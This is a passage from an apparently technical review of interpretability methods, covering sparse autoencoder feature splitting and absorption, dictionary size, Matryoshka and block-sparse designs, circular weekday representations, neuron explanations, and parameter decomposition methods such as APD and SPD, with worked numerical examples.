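Minimising description length also doesn't always keep independent features separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, two of which are active on each input. A larger one can have nine, such as "blue square", with only one active. If all nine combinations are equally common, describing an input takes 5.5 bits with the six features and 4.5 with the nine, even though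 colour and shape are independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, it takes 9.4 bits with 20 separate features and 8.1 with 100 combined ones. The 20 features are clearly better for a reader, who would otherwise have to learn five times as many, but these totals don't reflect that because they leave out the length of the dictionary.

### Feature absorption

A split can also damage the broad feature it leaves behind. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A different feature, for variants of "short", was active instead.

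Chanin and colleagues tested which feature the network used to identify S as the first letter of "short". They switched off the active features one at a time and measured how far the network's score for S still exceeded its scores for other letters. Only switching off the "short" feature had a large effect, and that effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S". For that word, the "short" feature supplied the first-letter information in place of the general "starts with S" feature. They call this feature absorption.

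The same pressure towards a low L0 causes this. In a simulation with four features, one was active on 25% of inputs and another on 5%. When all the features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made the rarer feature occur only alongside the common one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The SAE now represented the rarer feature by the sum of both directions, and left the common feature inactive whenever the rarer one was active. This reduced the average number of active features for the pair from 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, with no loss of accuracy.

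Absorption is worse for a reader than an ordinary split. Chanin and colleagues also found a "starts with L" feature that had split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, and it is easy to see what each does. But the failure of the "starts with S" feature to activate on "short" doesn't show up in the examples that activate it most strongly, which all start with S. As with the low-sensitivity features, a reader can't conclude from an inactive feature that the concept is absent.

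Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by training a simple classifier on the raw activations to recognise each first letter. They counted an absorption when the classifier was correct, the matching features were all inactive, and a single other feature clearly supplied the first-letter information. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and more often in those with a larger D or a lower L0. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35%. The test covers only spelling, and it stops working in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the network has already moved the information to another token. It also misses cases in which several other features supply the information together, so the true rates may be higher.

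Narrow dictionaries can have the opposite fault of merging related features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Chanin and others that found this effect, called hedging, in an SAE with too few features. Setting L0 too low also produces mixtures of related features, and setting it too high produces mixtures of another kind. The choice of L0 therefore affects what the features are as well as how much there is to read.

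### No single right size

Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical, and define it as unique, complete and atomic (none of its members can be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling D each time. The table shows five of them, with the bound given above applied at 7 bits per activation.

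| D | L0 | Reconstruction error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

A token activates about as many features in the largest dictionary as in one a thirtieth of its size. Each doubling in size reduces the error by slightly less than the last, and no size stands out in the figures as the right one.

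To see what the extra features do, Leask and colleagues moved features from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 cut the smallest dictionary's error by almost 10%, so it had been incomplete. The other features mostly repeated information already in the smallest dictionary. Replacing their counterparts with them usually lowered L0, so part of a larger dictionary's extra capacity goes into representing the same things with fewer active features.

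The features in larger dictionaries also turned out not to be atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. For example, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

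The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE was applied to the SAE's weights, so it doesn't show whether the network itself builds "Einstein" out of these parts. The evidence that small dictionaries miss features is stronger, because stitching measured the effect on real activations.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task. When they used the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a product review, the effect of D on accuracy varied between datasets, so their tests gave no simple rule for choosing a size. Someone who already knows which concept to look for may not need a dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large comparisons in which simple classifiers detected known concepts better than SAEs. They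 argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, which is a reason to prefer a large dictionary and a good way of searching it.

### Several granularities in one dictionary

If no single size is right, a dictionary could offer several at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in a tree, so that "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. The sender first reports whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, reports whether "bird" is too. The table shows the effect if animals appear in 25% of inputs and birds in 5%, as in the absorption simulation.

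| Features and code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird", sent separately | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

With separate features, the absorbed version has a shorter description than the intact one and is also sparser. With the tree, the intact version has the shortest description, though only by a small margin here. To prevent absorption, a designer therefore has to change the structure of the dictionary or its training, not just how they score ordinary SAEs.

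Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls, because each dictionary contains a smaller one. Their main SAE has 65,536 features in a fixed order, and its loss adds up five reconstruction errors:

loss = sum of ‖x − reconstruction from the first m features‖², for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

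The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the later features, so they become general. The later features can specialise because they only have to improve on that reconstruction.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows how a Matryoshka SAE prevents absorption. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 features, a separate "Lily" feature appeared and the general one stopped activating on "Lily". In a Matryoshka SAE, the "Lily" feature comes late in the order, so the smaller nested dictionaries don't include it. If the general feature stopped activating on "Lily", those dictionaries would reconstruct the word badly and the loss would rise. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature with no such gaps.

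Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size on Gemma-2-2B, at 40 active features per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to recognise a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | about 50% longer |

The loss of two percentage points is to be expected, because keeping "female word" active alongside "Lily" uses two of the 40 places, where an absorbed feature would use one. In return, a reader can start with the general features. At one minute per feature, reading the first 2,048 would take 34 hours, compared with about 27 working weeks for the full dictionary. Language models predicted when features would be active about equally well for both designs.

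Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two measures of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a later audit by David Chanin, the lead researcher of the absorption study, which found that both scores could get worse as training went on. On one of the measures, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored better than a dictionary of perfectly correct features. Chanin recommends against using either measure. He didn't examine the absorption measure, and Matryoshka SAEs still do better on another measure of separation that passed the audit.

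A more basic objection is that the designer imposes the hierarchy. Shi and colleagues note that nesting doesn't show that the network itself organises features this way. In a synthetic test they mention, where all features were unrelated and equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features and a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. This is an extreme case, since language probably has a good deal of hierarchy, but it means a tidy hierarchy in the dictionary could come from the training method. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

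### Whether larger dictionaries settle down

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) most directly challenge the view that no dictionary size is right. They assume that a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features, and prove that larger dictionaries then recover more of these features, starting with the most common. The proof requires L0 to match the number of atomic features active on an input. The guarantee is also weak. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size D.

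On this theory, splitting is a problem in medium-sized dictionaries. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for only one feature learns the general "pet" feature. With room for two, it does best with one feature for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so it has no general "pet" feature. With room for three, it can learn all the original features, including "pet".

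Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Some general features also vanished and returned, as predicted. In the smallest dictionary, the feature for texts starting with "a" was active on 96% of texts starting with "ab". That share fell to 24% in a dictionary with 2,048 features and was 95% in the largest.

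When Peng and colleagues raised L0 in the smaller dictionaries to the level of the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that much of what researchers have blamed on large dictionaries may be due to allowing too few active features. This could explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose L0 stayed near 40 while D grew 128-fold. The disagreement isn't resolved, because the two teams studied different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues list activations inside language models as the next thing to test. Finding matches for 70% of 4,096 features is also weak evidence that the other features in a dictionary of 131,072 are stable.

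*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal dictionary must meet. Features are recovered reliably when turning one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. "Animal" and "bird" fail this condition, because turning off "animal" rules out "bird". But trained SAEs may not be optimal. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. None merged features in the way that theory predicts, either.

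The usual scores are a poor guide to the right dictionary size. Shi and colleagues report a benchmark in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but also increased absorption for every design except Matryoshka. They also froze part of an SAE at its random starting values, or kept its feature directions close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so that score hardly depends on whether the SAE has learned its directions.

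If Peng and colleagues are right, fixing splitting requires a larger dictionary with more active features, whereas a reader with limited memory needs a smaller one with fewer. Their largest SAE has 128 active features for each text and contains 114,762 pairs of a general feature and a more specific one. These pairs form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. A reader could start from the general features and follow only the chains relevant to a question, much as the practitioners in the news study moved between groups and single features. Peng and colleagues extracted these chains from the SAE but didn't test them with readers.

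## Using fewer components with richer content

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, so it needs several features to represent a concept that varies in more than one way. Researchers can instead put more content into one component by giving it a plane or a larger subspace, or by writing a longer description of it.

### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

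Suppose the days are evenly spaced, with Monday at 0°. Neighbouring days are then 360/7, or about 51.4°, apart, and one rule gives the day that comes k days later:

new angle = old angle + k × 51.4°

Friday is at 205.7°. Five days later, the angle is 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, and that is Wednesday.

| | Seven separate directions | One plane |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 7 | 1 |
| Numbers needed to locate a day | 1 | 2 |
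| Rules for "next day" | 7 | 1 rotation |
| Rules for "k days later", with k from 1 to 7 | 49 | The same rotation, repeated k times |

The plane is a single component, but it is harder to read than a direction. A reader can learn from a few examples that a direction means "Tuesday". In the plane, the horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the reader has to combine both coordinates into an angle. People can easily relate two variables, but the real feature is slightly more complicated. Engels and colleagues describe it as closer to a cone, with a third dimension for intensity that sets the size of the circle.

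### Testing whether a plane can be split

Any plane can be written as two directions, so finding a circle doesn't prove that the plane should be treated as one component. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, as with one direction for each breed of dog.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates (how many bits one gives about the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A feature is a good candidate for a single component if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

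We can work out both scores for seven equally common days placed exactly on a circle. At the rotation that makes the two coordinates least dependent, one coordinate gives 1.95 bits of information about the other, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. For independent coordinates, this score would be zero. A narrow band can contain at most two of the seven days, so the mixture index is 2/7. If each day had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, six of the seven days would have a value of zero along the Monday direction, and the index would be 6/7.

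Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two scores combined. That is a good result for an automatic search, but most of the top groups were something else. Engels and colleagues don't know whether they failed to understand those groups or there are few multidimensional features to find. They also note that the definitions are purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that the network uses the plane as a unit.

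### What the network does with the circle

To test that, Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the starting day to another position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. These models therefore use the circle to identify the day the question starts from.

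A model that represents months or weekdays on a circle may not find the answer by rotating that circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for that rotation in a later model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens in layer 18, and no circle of months or weekdays reliably appears at that position until layers 22 to 25.

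The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from the question about August into a plain sum. The model then tended to output 14. Across questions about months, it gave the expected sum (or that sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month. The model can also get the sum right but the month wrong, as with some questions about twenty months after October.

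The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's main block, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the block lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers but not a seven-day week.

The rotation rule therefore gives the right answers through the wrong steps, at least in this model, which makes it behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful. The correct explanation has an extra step, converting a number back to a day, but it saves components elsewhere because four tasks share one adder. Feucht and colleagues haven't worked out how the conversion happens, and they caution that other models may work differently.

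Points between the days on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

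When a prompt was unsure between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A reader can then replace the angle with the name of a day and a strength, which makes the component easier to understand but removes much of its advantage over seven directions. Weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven of them, and a quantity that varies continuously gives a better reason to use a plane.

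### Learning groups of directions

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle, and an SAE may use only one direction at a time to represent it. The SAE needs 32 directions to keep the error within 10% of the circle's radius, and 315 to keep it within 1%. If it can use two directions at once, a total of three is enough to represent every position exactly.

More generally, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and only k directions can be active, with k less than d, the number of directions grows at least in proportion to

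(1 / error)^((d − k) / k)

The result doesn't apply to seven fixed points, which seven directions can represent perfectly.

Allowing more active directions doesn't remove the pressure to split the circle, because SAE training often penalises the sum of the activations. With three directions 120° apart, a point on the circle halfway between two of them needs an activation of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A new direction pointing at it would need only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this penalty favours extra directions even when the existing ones can reconstruct everything. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a toy model, where SAEs slightly lowered their loss by covering a circle with more directions.

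The splitting is also untidy. A manifold is a curved shape such as a circle or a bent sheet. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two clean ways to represent one. A small fixed group of directions can span the whole shape, or many directions can each cover a small patch. They found that SAEs mix the two. Some directions cover narrow patches, while others duplicate each other, so someone who reads one direction at a time would never see the shape.

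Several methods from 2026 learn the groups directly. Dalili and Mahdavi's method switches whole groups on or off and penalises dimensions that a group doesn't need. In Mistral 7B, 77 directions in an ordinary SAE responded to month names, compared with 8 groups in theirs. The two main groups held 67% of the activity on month names, while the SAE's twelve main directions held 28%. One of the two groups contained the months in a complete ring. On GPT-2, the method reduced feature absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately than an SAE with the same budget.

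*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, which use blocks with a fixed number of dimensions and keep only the most active blocks on each input. This shortens descriptions because one name identifies a whole block. Naming 20 active blocks out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits. If each block has three dimensions, naming the same 60 dimensions individually out of 30,000 would take about 620 bits. Larger blocks also leave less of the activation unexplained, but each active block takes more coordinates to describe. On DINOv3, an image model, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. Blocks allowed 16 dimensions still used only about three on average.

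Their clearest example is curve orientation, a continuous feature. InceptionV1, an older image model, has a well-known family of neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. One block replaced the whole family and stayed active at every angle. But 89% of its variation lies in three separate circles, traced once, twice and three times respectively as a curve makes a full turn. A component that responds to curves at about 40° is much easier to understand, although it takes many such components to cover every angle.

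Block methods also don't reliably give one component per feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used synthetic data with 128 known features, half straight and half curved. The best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching SAE direction. Grouping the SAE's directions after training raised the SAE's figure to 65%, or 59% when features tended to occur together. However, some curved features split across two blocks, and some blocks absorbed up to three straight features. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%.

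Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four ways of training a mixture of block sizes, so that simple features would get small blocks and complex features large ones. All four failed, including one that penalized each block for its number of dimensions. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but features got stuck in blocks early in training. Training can therefore produce the wrong components even when the penalty for complexity is sensible.

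### When to merge parts

Independent additivity, the requirement of Ayonrinde and colleagues that each feature be understandable on its own, can also help to decide what counts as one component. It holds when the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

explanation(A and B together) ≈ explanation(A) + explanation(B)

Components can be understood separately if someone who understands each one also understands them in combination. "Big" and "blue" pass this test, because someone who understands both words understands "big blue ball". If the features in a dictionary of 25,000 didn't pass, a reader would have to check about 312 million pairs for interactions. The test can also be used to decide which parts to merge, with those that fail treated as one component. Ayonrinde and colleagues accordingly allow a subspace, or a tree of related features,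 to count as one unit.

Whether the test merges the two coordinates of the weekday plane depends on whether we apply it to activations or to meanings. The coordinates' contributions to an activation add perfectly. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that this is true of any linear decoder, so a test on activations alone would never give us a reason to merge anything. Applying the test to meanings correctly leads us to merge the two coordinates, because "Tuesday or Sunday" on one axis is not a useful piece of information that can be added to another.

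The rule works less well for the arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. In "three days after Friday", the answer depends on both the day and the number. If all seven offsets are equally common, knowing only that the question starts from Friday leaves every answer equally likely. The two parts fail the test, so under the rule we should merge them, giving one component with 49 combinations for weekdays, another with 144 for months and a third with 576 for hours. The network uses a simpler method, keeping the two inputs separate and combining them in an adder that all three tasks share.

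Merging therefore works well when parts interact mainly with each other, like the two coordinates. When the same interaction recurs across many parts, it is better to keep the parts separate and make the interaction its own component. Such interactions also limit Ayonrinde and colleagues' claim that their principle lets a person change one feature and understand the effect without considering the others. For example, a person can predict how changing Friday to Saturday affects the answer only if they also know the number of days.

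### Longer descriptions of single neurons

The description of a component can also become richer while the component itself stays the same. An earlier method described a neuron in an image model by the one concept whose regions in a set of labelled images best matched the places where the neuron was most active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", such as "(water or river) and not blue". It scored each formula by its intersection over union, which is the area that both the formula and the neuron cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

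Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average score by 68%, but only from 0.059 to 0.099. Longer formulas added little. If the formula and the neuron cover equally large areas, 11% of each area overlaps at a score of 0.059 and 18% at 0.099. The reader has to follow as many as ten concepts instead of one and still gets a poor description of where the neuron is active.

The formulas did capture something real, because Mu and Andreas could use them to fool the network by pasting suitable patches into images. But a better description doesn't make a neuron that responds to unrelated things a good component, because the formula just lists those things.

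*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) points out that explaining only a neuron's highest activations gives a partial view. To cover a broader range, it gives each neuron several logical formulas, one for each range of activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* replaces the logical formula with a weighted sum of concepts. The sum may contain just as many concepts, but a reader can consider them one at a time because each contributes separately to the prediction. In a formula, a term such as "not blue" has no effect unless the rest of the formula is true.

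An M-of-N rule is a more compact way to combine many conditions. It is true if at least M of N conditions hold, as in "at least five of these ten inputs are active". Writing this example with only "and" and "or" takes 252 combinations of five inputs. M-of-N rules suit neurons because a neuron adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If the relevant inputs have equal weights, an M-of-N rule describes the neuron exactly.

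In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez searched for rules that best balanced complexity against accuracy. In the final layer, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units were often more than 99% accurate, so a longer rule could gain less than one percentage point. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough. They suggest that, in general, it may be impossible to explain a network's internal logic by extracting rules. Richer descriptions worked best where the units were already close to the categories people use.

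### Neurons and principal components in AlexNet

If neurons are poor components, a different set of directions might be both smaller and easier to interpret. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The first principal component is the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction that captures the most remaining variation. Each component typically combines many neurons.

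In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, explaining 80% of the variance in the activations takes 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Directions with high variance may not affect the network's output, so Dey and colleagues also removed directions and measured the loss of accuracy. In most layers, removing the leading principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance.

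The user study illustrated each direction with a row of images running from one end to the other. The 22 participants saw two versions of each row, one shuffled, and had to pick the one with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with principal components in every layer, and the gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

Measured by parameters, these components are much more complex than neurons. Identifying one of the 4,096 neurons takes 12 bits, while specifying a principal component takes 4,096 numbers. But the participants looked at images, and a direction with thousands of weights can still produce an obvious sequence of images. The study is good evidence that distributing a component over many neurons doesn't by itself make it harder to interpret. It also suggests that neurons are not on the frontier, since the principal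 components were both fewer and easier to interpret.

However, the task may have favoured principal components. In that layer, each of the 42 components accounts for about 1.9% of the variance on average, compared with about 0.03% for each of the 2,782 neurons. Moving along a single neuron's direction therefore barely changes the activation, so the images chosen to illustrate it may differ mostly for other reasons. Participants also only had to recognise the right order, which is easier than naming what changes, and they judged one direction at a time.

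*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) reports human studies in which explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. By that standard, 42 components are already too many for someone to use together, even though they cover four fifths of the variance in just one of AlexNet's eight layers.

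## Splitting the weights into few active and simple parts

SAE features, blocks of directions and principal components all divide up a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. A list of active features can show what the network represents at one point, but not how the weights compute the activations at the next. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore divide up the weights instead.

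Their example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single pattern of numbers, spread over the weights, to hold it. Subtracting that pattern from the weights should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

Dividing the weights also limits how finely a decomposition can split a layer, because the components must add up to the layer's weights. A dictionary of features has no fixed total to match, so it can always grow. Suppose a layer only applies a linear map, such as a rotation. A transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, can keep lowering its loss by learning narrower features for particular inputs. Splitting the weights this way brings no benefit, and the best decomposition is a single component that performs the whole map.

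### Three requirements

Braun and colleagues call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component is a complete set of weights, the same size as the network's own, although many of its numbers may be close to zero. Training adjusts the components to reduce

loss = faithfulness error + β × minimality error + α × simplicity penalty

The faithfulness error is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components, which is a stricter test than matching outputs.

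The minimality error measures how closely a few components can reproduce the network's output. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimates. The error is the difference between this output and the original one. The designer chooses k, the average number of components kept per input across a batch, as in a BatchTopK SAE.

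The simplicity penalty depends on rank. A rank-one matrix measures how strongly its input matches a fixed list of numbers, then outputs a second fixed list multiplied by that strength. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A rank-one component of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers to write down, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix.

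Like L0, rank gives training no useful gradient, so APD instead uses

simplicity penalty = sum of λᵖ over the rank-one parts of all active components

where λ is the strength of a part (its singular value) and p was 0.9 or 1 in the experiments. With p at 0.9, one part of strength 2 adds 1.87 to the penalty, while two parts of strength 1 add 2, so the penalty favours fewer parts.

### The exchange rate between components and rank

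Braun and colleagues derive these penalties from minimum description length. For one input, their ideal loss is

bits = (number of active components) × log₂ C + α × (total rank of active components)

where C is the total number of components. If every component has rank one, this is the same kind of code that Ayonrinde and colleagues used for SAEs. The new element is that components can merge. Two rank-one parts that always act together take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components and log₂ C + 2α bits as one component of rank two, so merging them always saves bits.

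But if the parts sometimes act alone, merging them means the description includes an inactive part whenever only one is active. The table shows the average bits per input for two parts that are each active on 10% of inputs, with 1,024 components in total.

| Both parts active on | Bits if separate | Bits if merged | Merging is shorter if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs (always together) | 2.0 + 0.20α | 1.0 + 0.20α | always |
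| 8% of inputs | 2.0 + 0.20α | 1.2 + 0.24α | α is below 20 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 2.0 + 0.20α | 1.9 + 0.38α | α is below 0.56 |

α sets the granularity of the split, and nothing in the network determines its right value. When α is zero, everything merges into one component, which is the original network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

### Too few active components, or too many

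Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they had a good idea of what the components should be. The first network represents five features in two dimensions, so the expected components are five rank-one matrices, one per feature. Standard ways of factorising a matrix couldn't find them, because they give at most two components for a matrix of rank two. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, they were about 6% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the components shrink because the simplicity penalty conflicts with the need to match the network's output.

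The second network has 50 neurons and computes 100 functions, one for each of its inputs. Each function doubles its input if it is positive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The network spreads each function over several neurons. APD started with 130 components and found one component for each function. Switching off a random half of the components, while keeping the ones an input needed, hardly changed the output.

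How APD divided the functions among components depended on k. On average, one of the 100 inputs was active at a time. With k set to 1.28, most batches had more active components than active inputs, and APD spread some functions over several components. Keeping only one component caused large errors for those functions. With k set to 1, APD spread out fewer functions, but more components performed two functions each. As the trade-off predicts, the pressure to use few components made these components more complex. This raised the simplicity penalty, but the network needed fewer components when several inputs were active.

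In a two-layer version of this network, Braun and colleagues avoided both faults by forcing every component to have rank one within each layer. A rank-one component can't hold two of these functions, and even with k at 1.28, almost no functions were spread over several components.

### Fixing the form of the pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, based a new method, SPD, on a similar restriction. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Since every piece has the same simple form, SPD needs no simplicity penalty.

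SPD also does without k. For each piece, a very small network predicts its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). SPD then multiplies the piece by

g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A fully needed piece stays as it is, while an unneeded one can end up at any strength from zero to full. Training penalises any change in the output, and separately penalises high values of g. The number of active pieces can therefore differ from input to input.

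The random strengths rule out decompositions that reproduce the network's outputs only when the unused pieces are switched off completely. For example, a network with a single weight of 1 outputs its input unchanged. A decomposition could have one piece of weight 1 for positive inputs, another of weight 1 for negative inputs, and a third of weight −1 so that the pieces sum to 1. Using only the first or second piece reproduces every output. But if the first piece is on and the other two have random strengths, the total weight can be anything from 0 to 2, and the output is usually wrong. A decomposition into a single piece of weight 1 always gives the right output. The same test rules out a decomposition that memorises each input with a separate piece.

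On the five-feature network, SPD recovered the right directions and came within 1% of the right lengths. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a matrix that copies both dimensions unchanged. APD failed on this network. SPD had 20 pieces available for each matrix and used seven in all, five for the features and two for the copying matrix.

APD and SPD gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into 100 simple parts, but SPD split it into 50 pieces, many of which were needed at once when a single input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these pieces form one complex component of rank 50, and that APD's split was wrong because k was poorly chosen.

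The penalty on importance still has to be tuned. When it was too weak, one input activated many pieces in the first matrix. When it was too strong, importance values fell well below 1, errors rose, and the rank-50 component split into about one piece per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this splitting disappeared when they corrected their code, which had allowed slightly negative strengths.

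### Grouping pieces afterwards

Restricting each piece to rank one postpones the choice of how large each component should be. A mechanism of rank 50 appears as 50 pieces, which needn't mean anything individually because many different sets of 50 pieces add up to the same matrix. The pieces have to be grouped before they can serve as components.

In the toy networks, the groups were obvious. For language models, the 2026 work by Bushnaq and colleagues introduces a grouping procedure with nearly the same cost as APD's ideal loss:

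cost = sum over groups of (times the group is needed) × (log₂ k + α × rank)

Here k is the number of groups, and a group counts as needed whenever any of its pieces is needed. The procedure starts with each piece in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random among the few merges that give the lowest objective so that it doesn't get stuck. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

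For two pieces that are needed equally often, merging lowers the cost if

α < ½ log₂ k × q / (1 − q)

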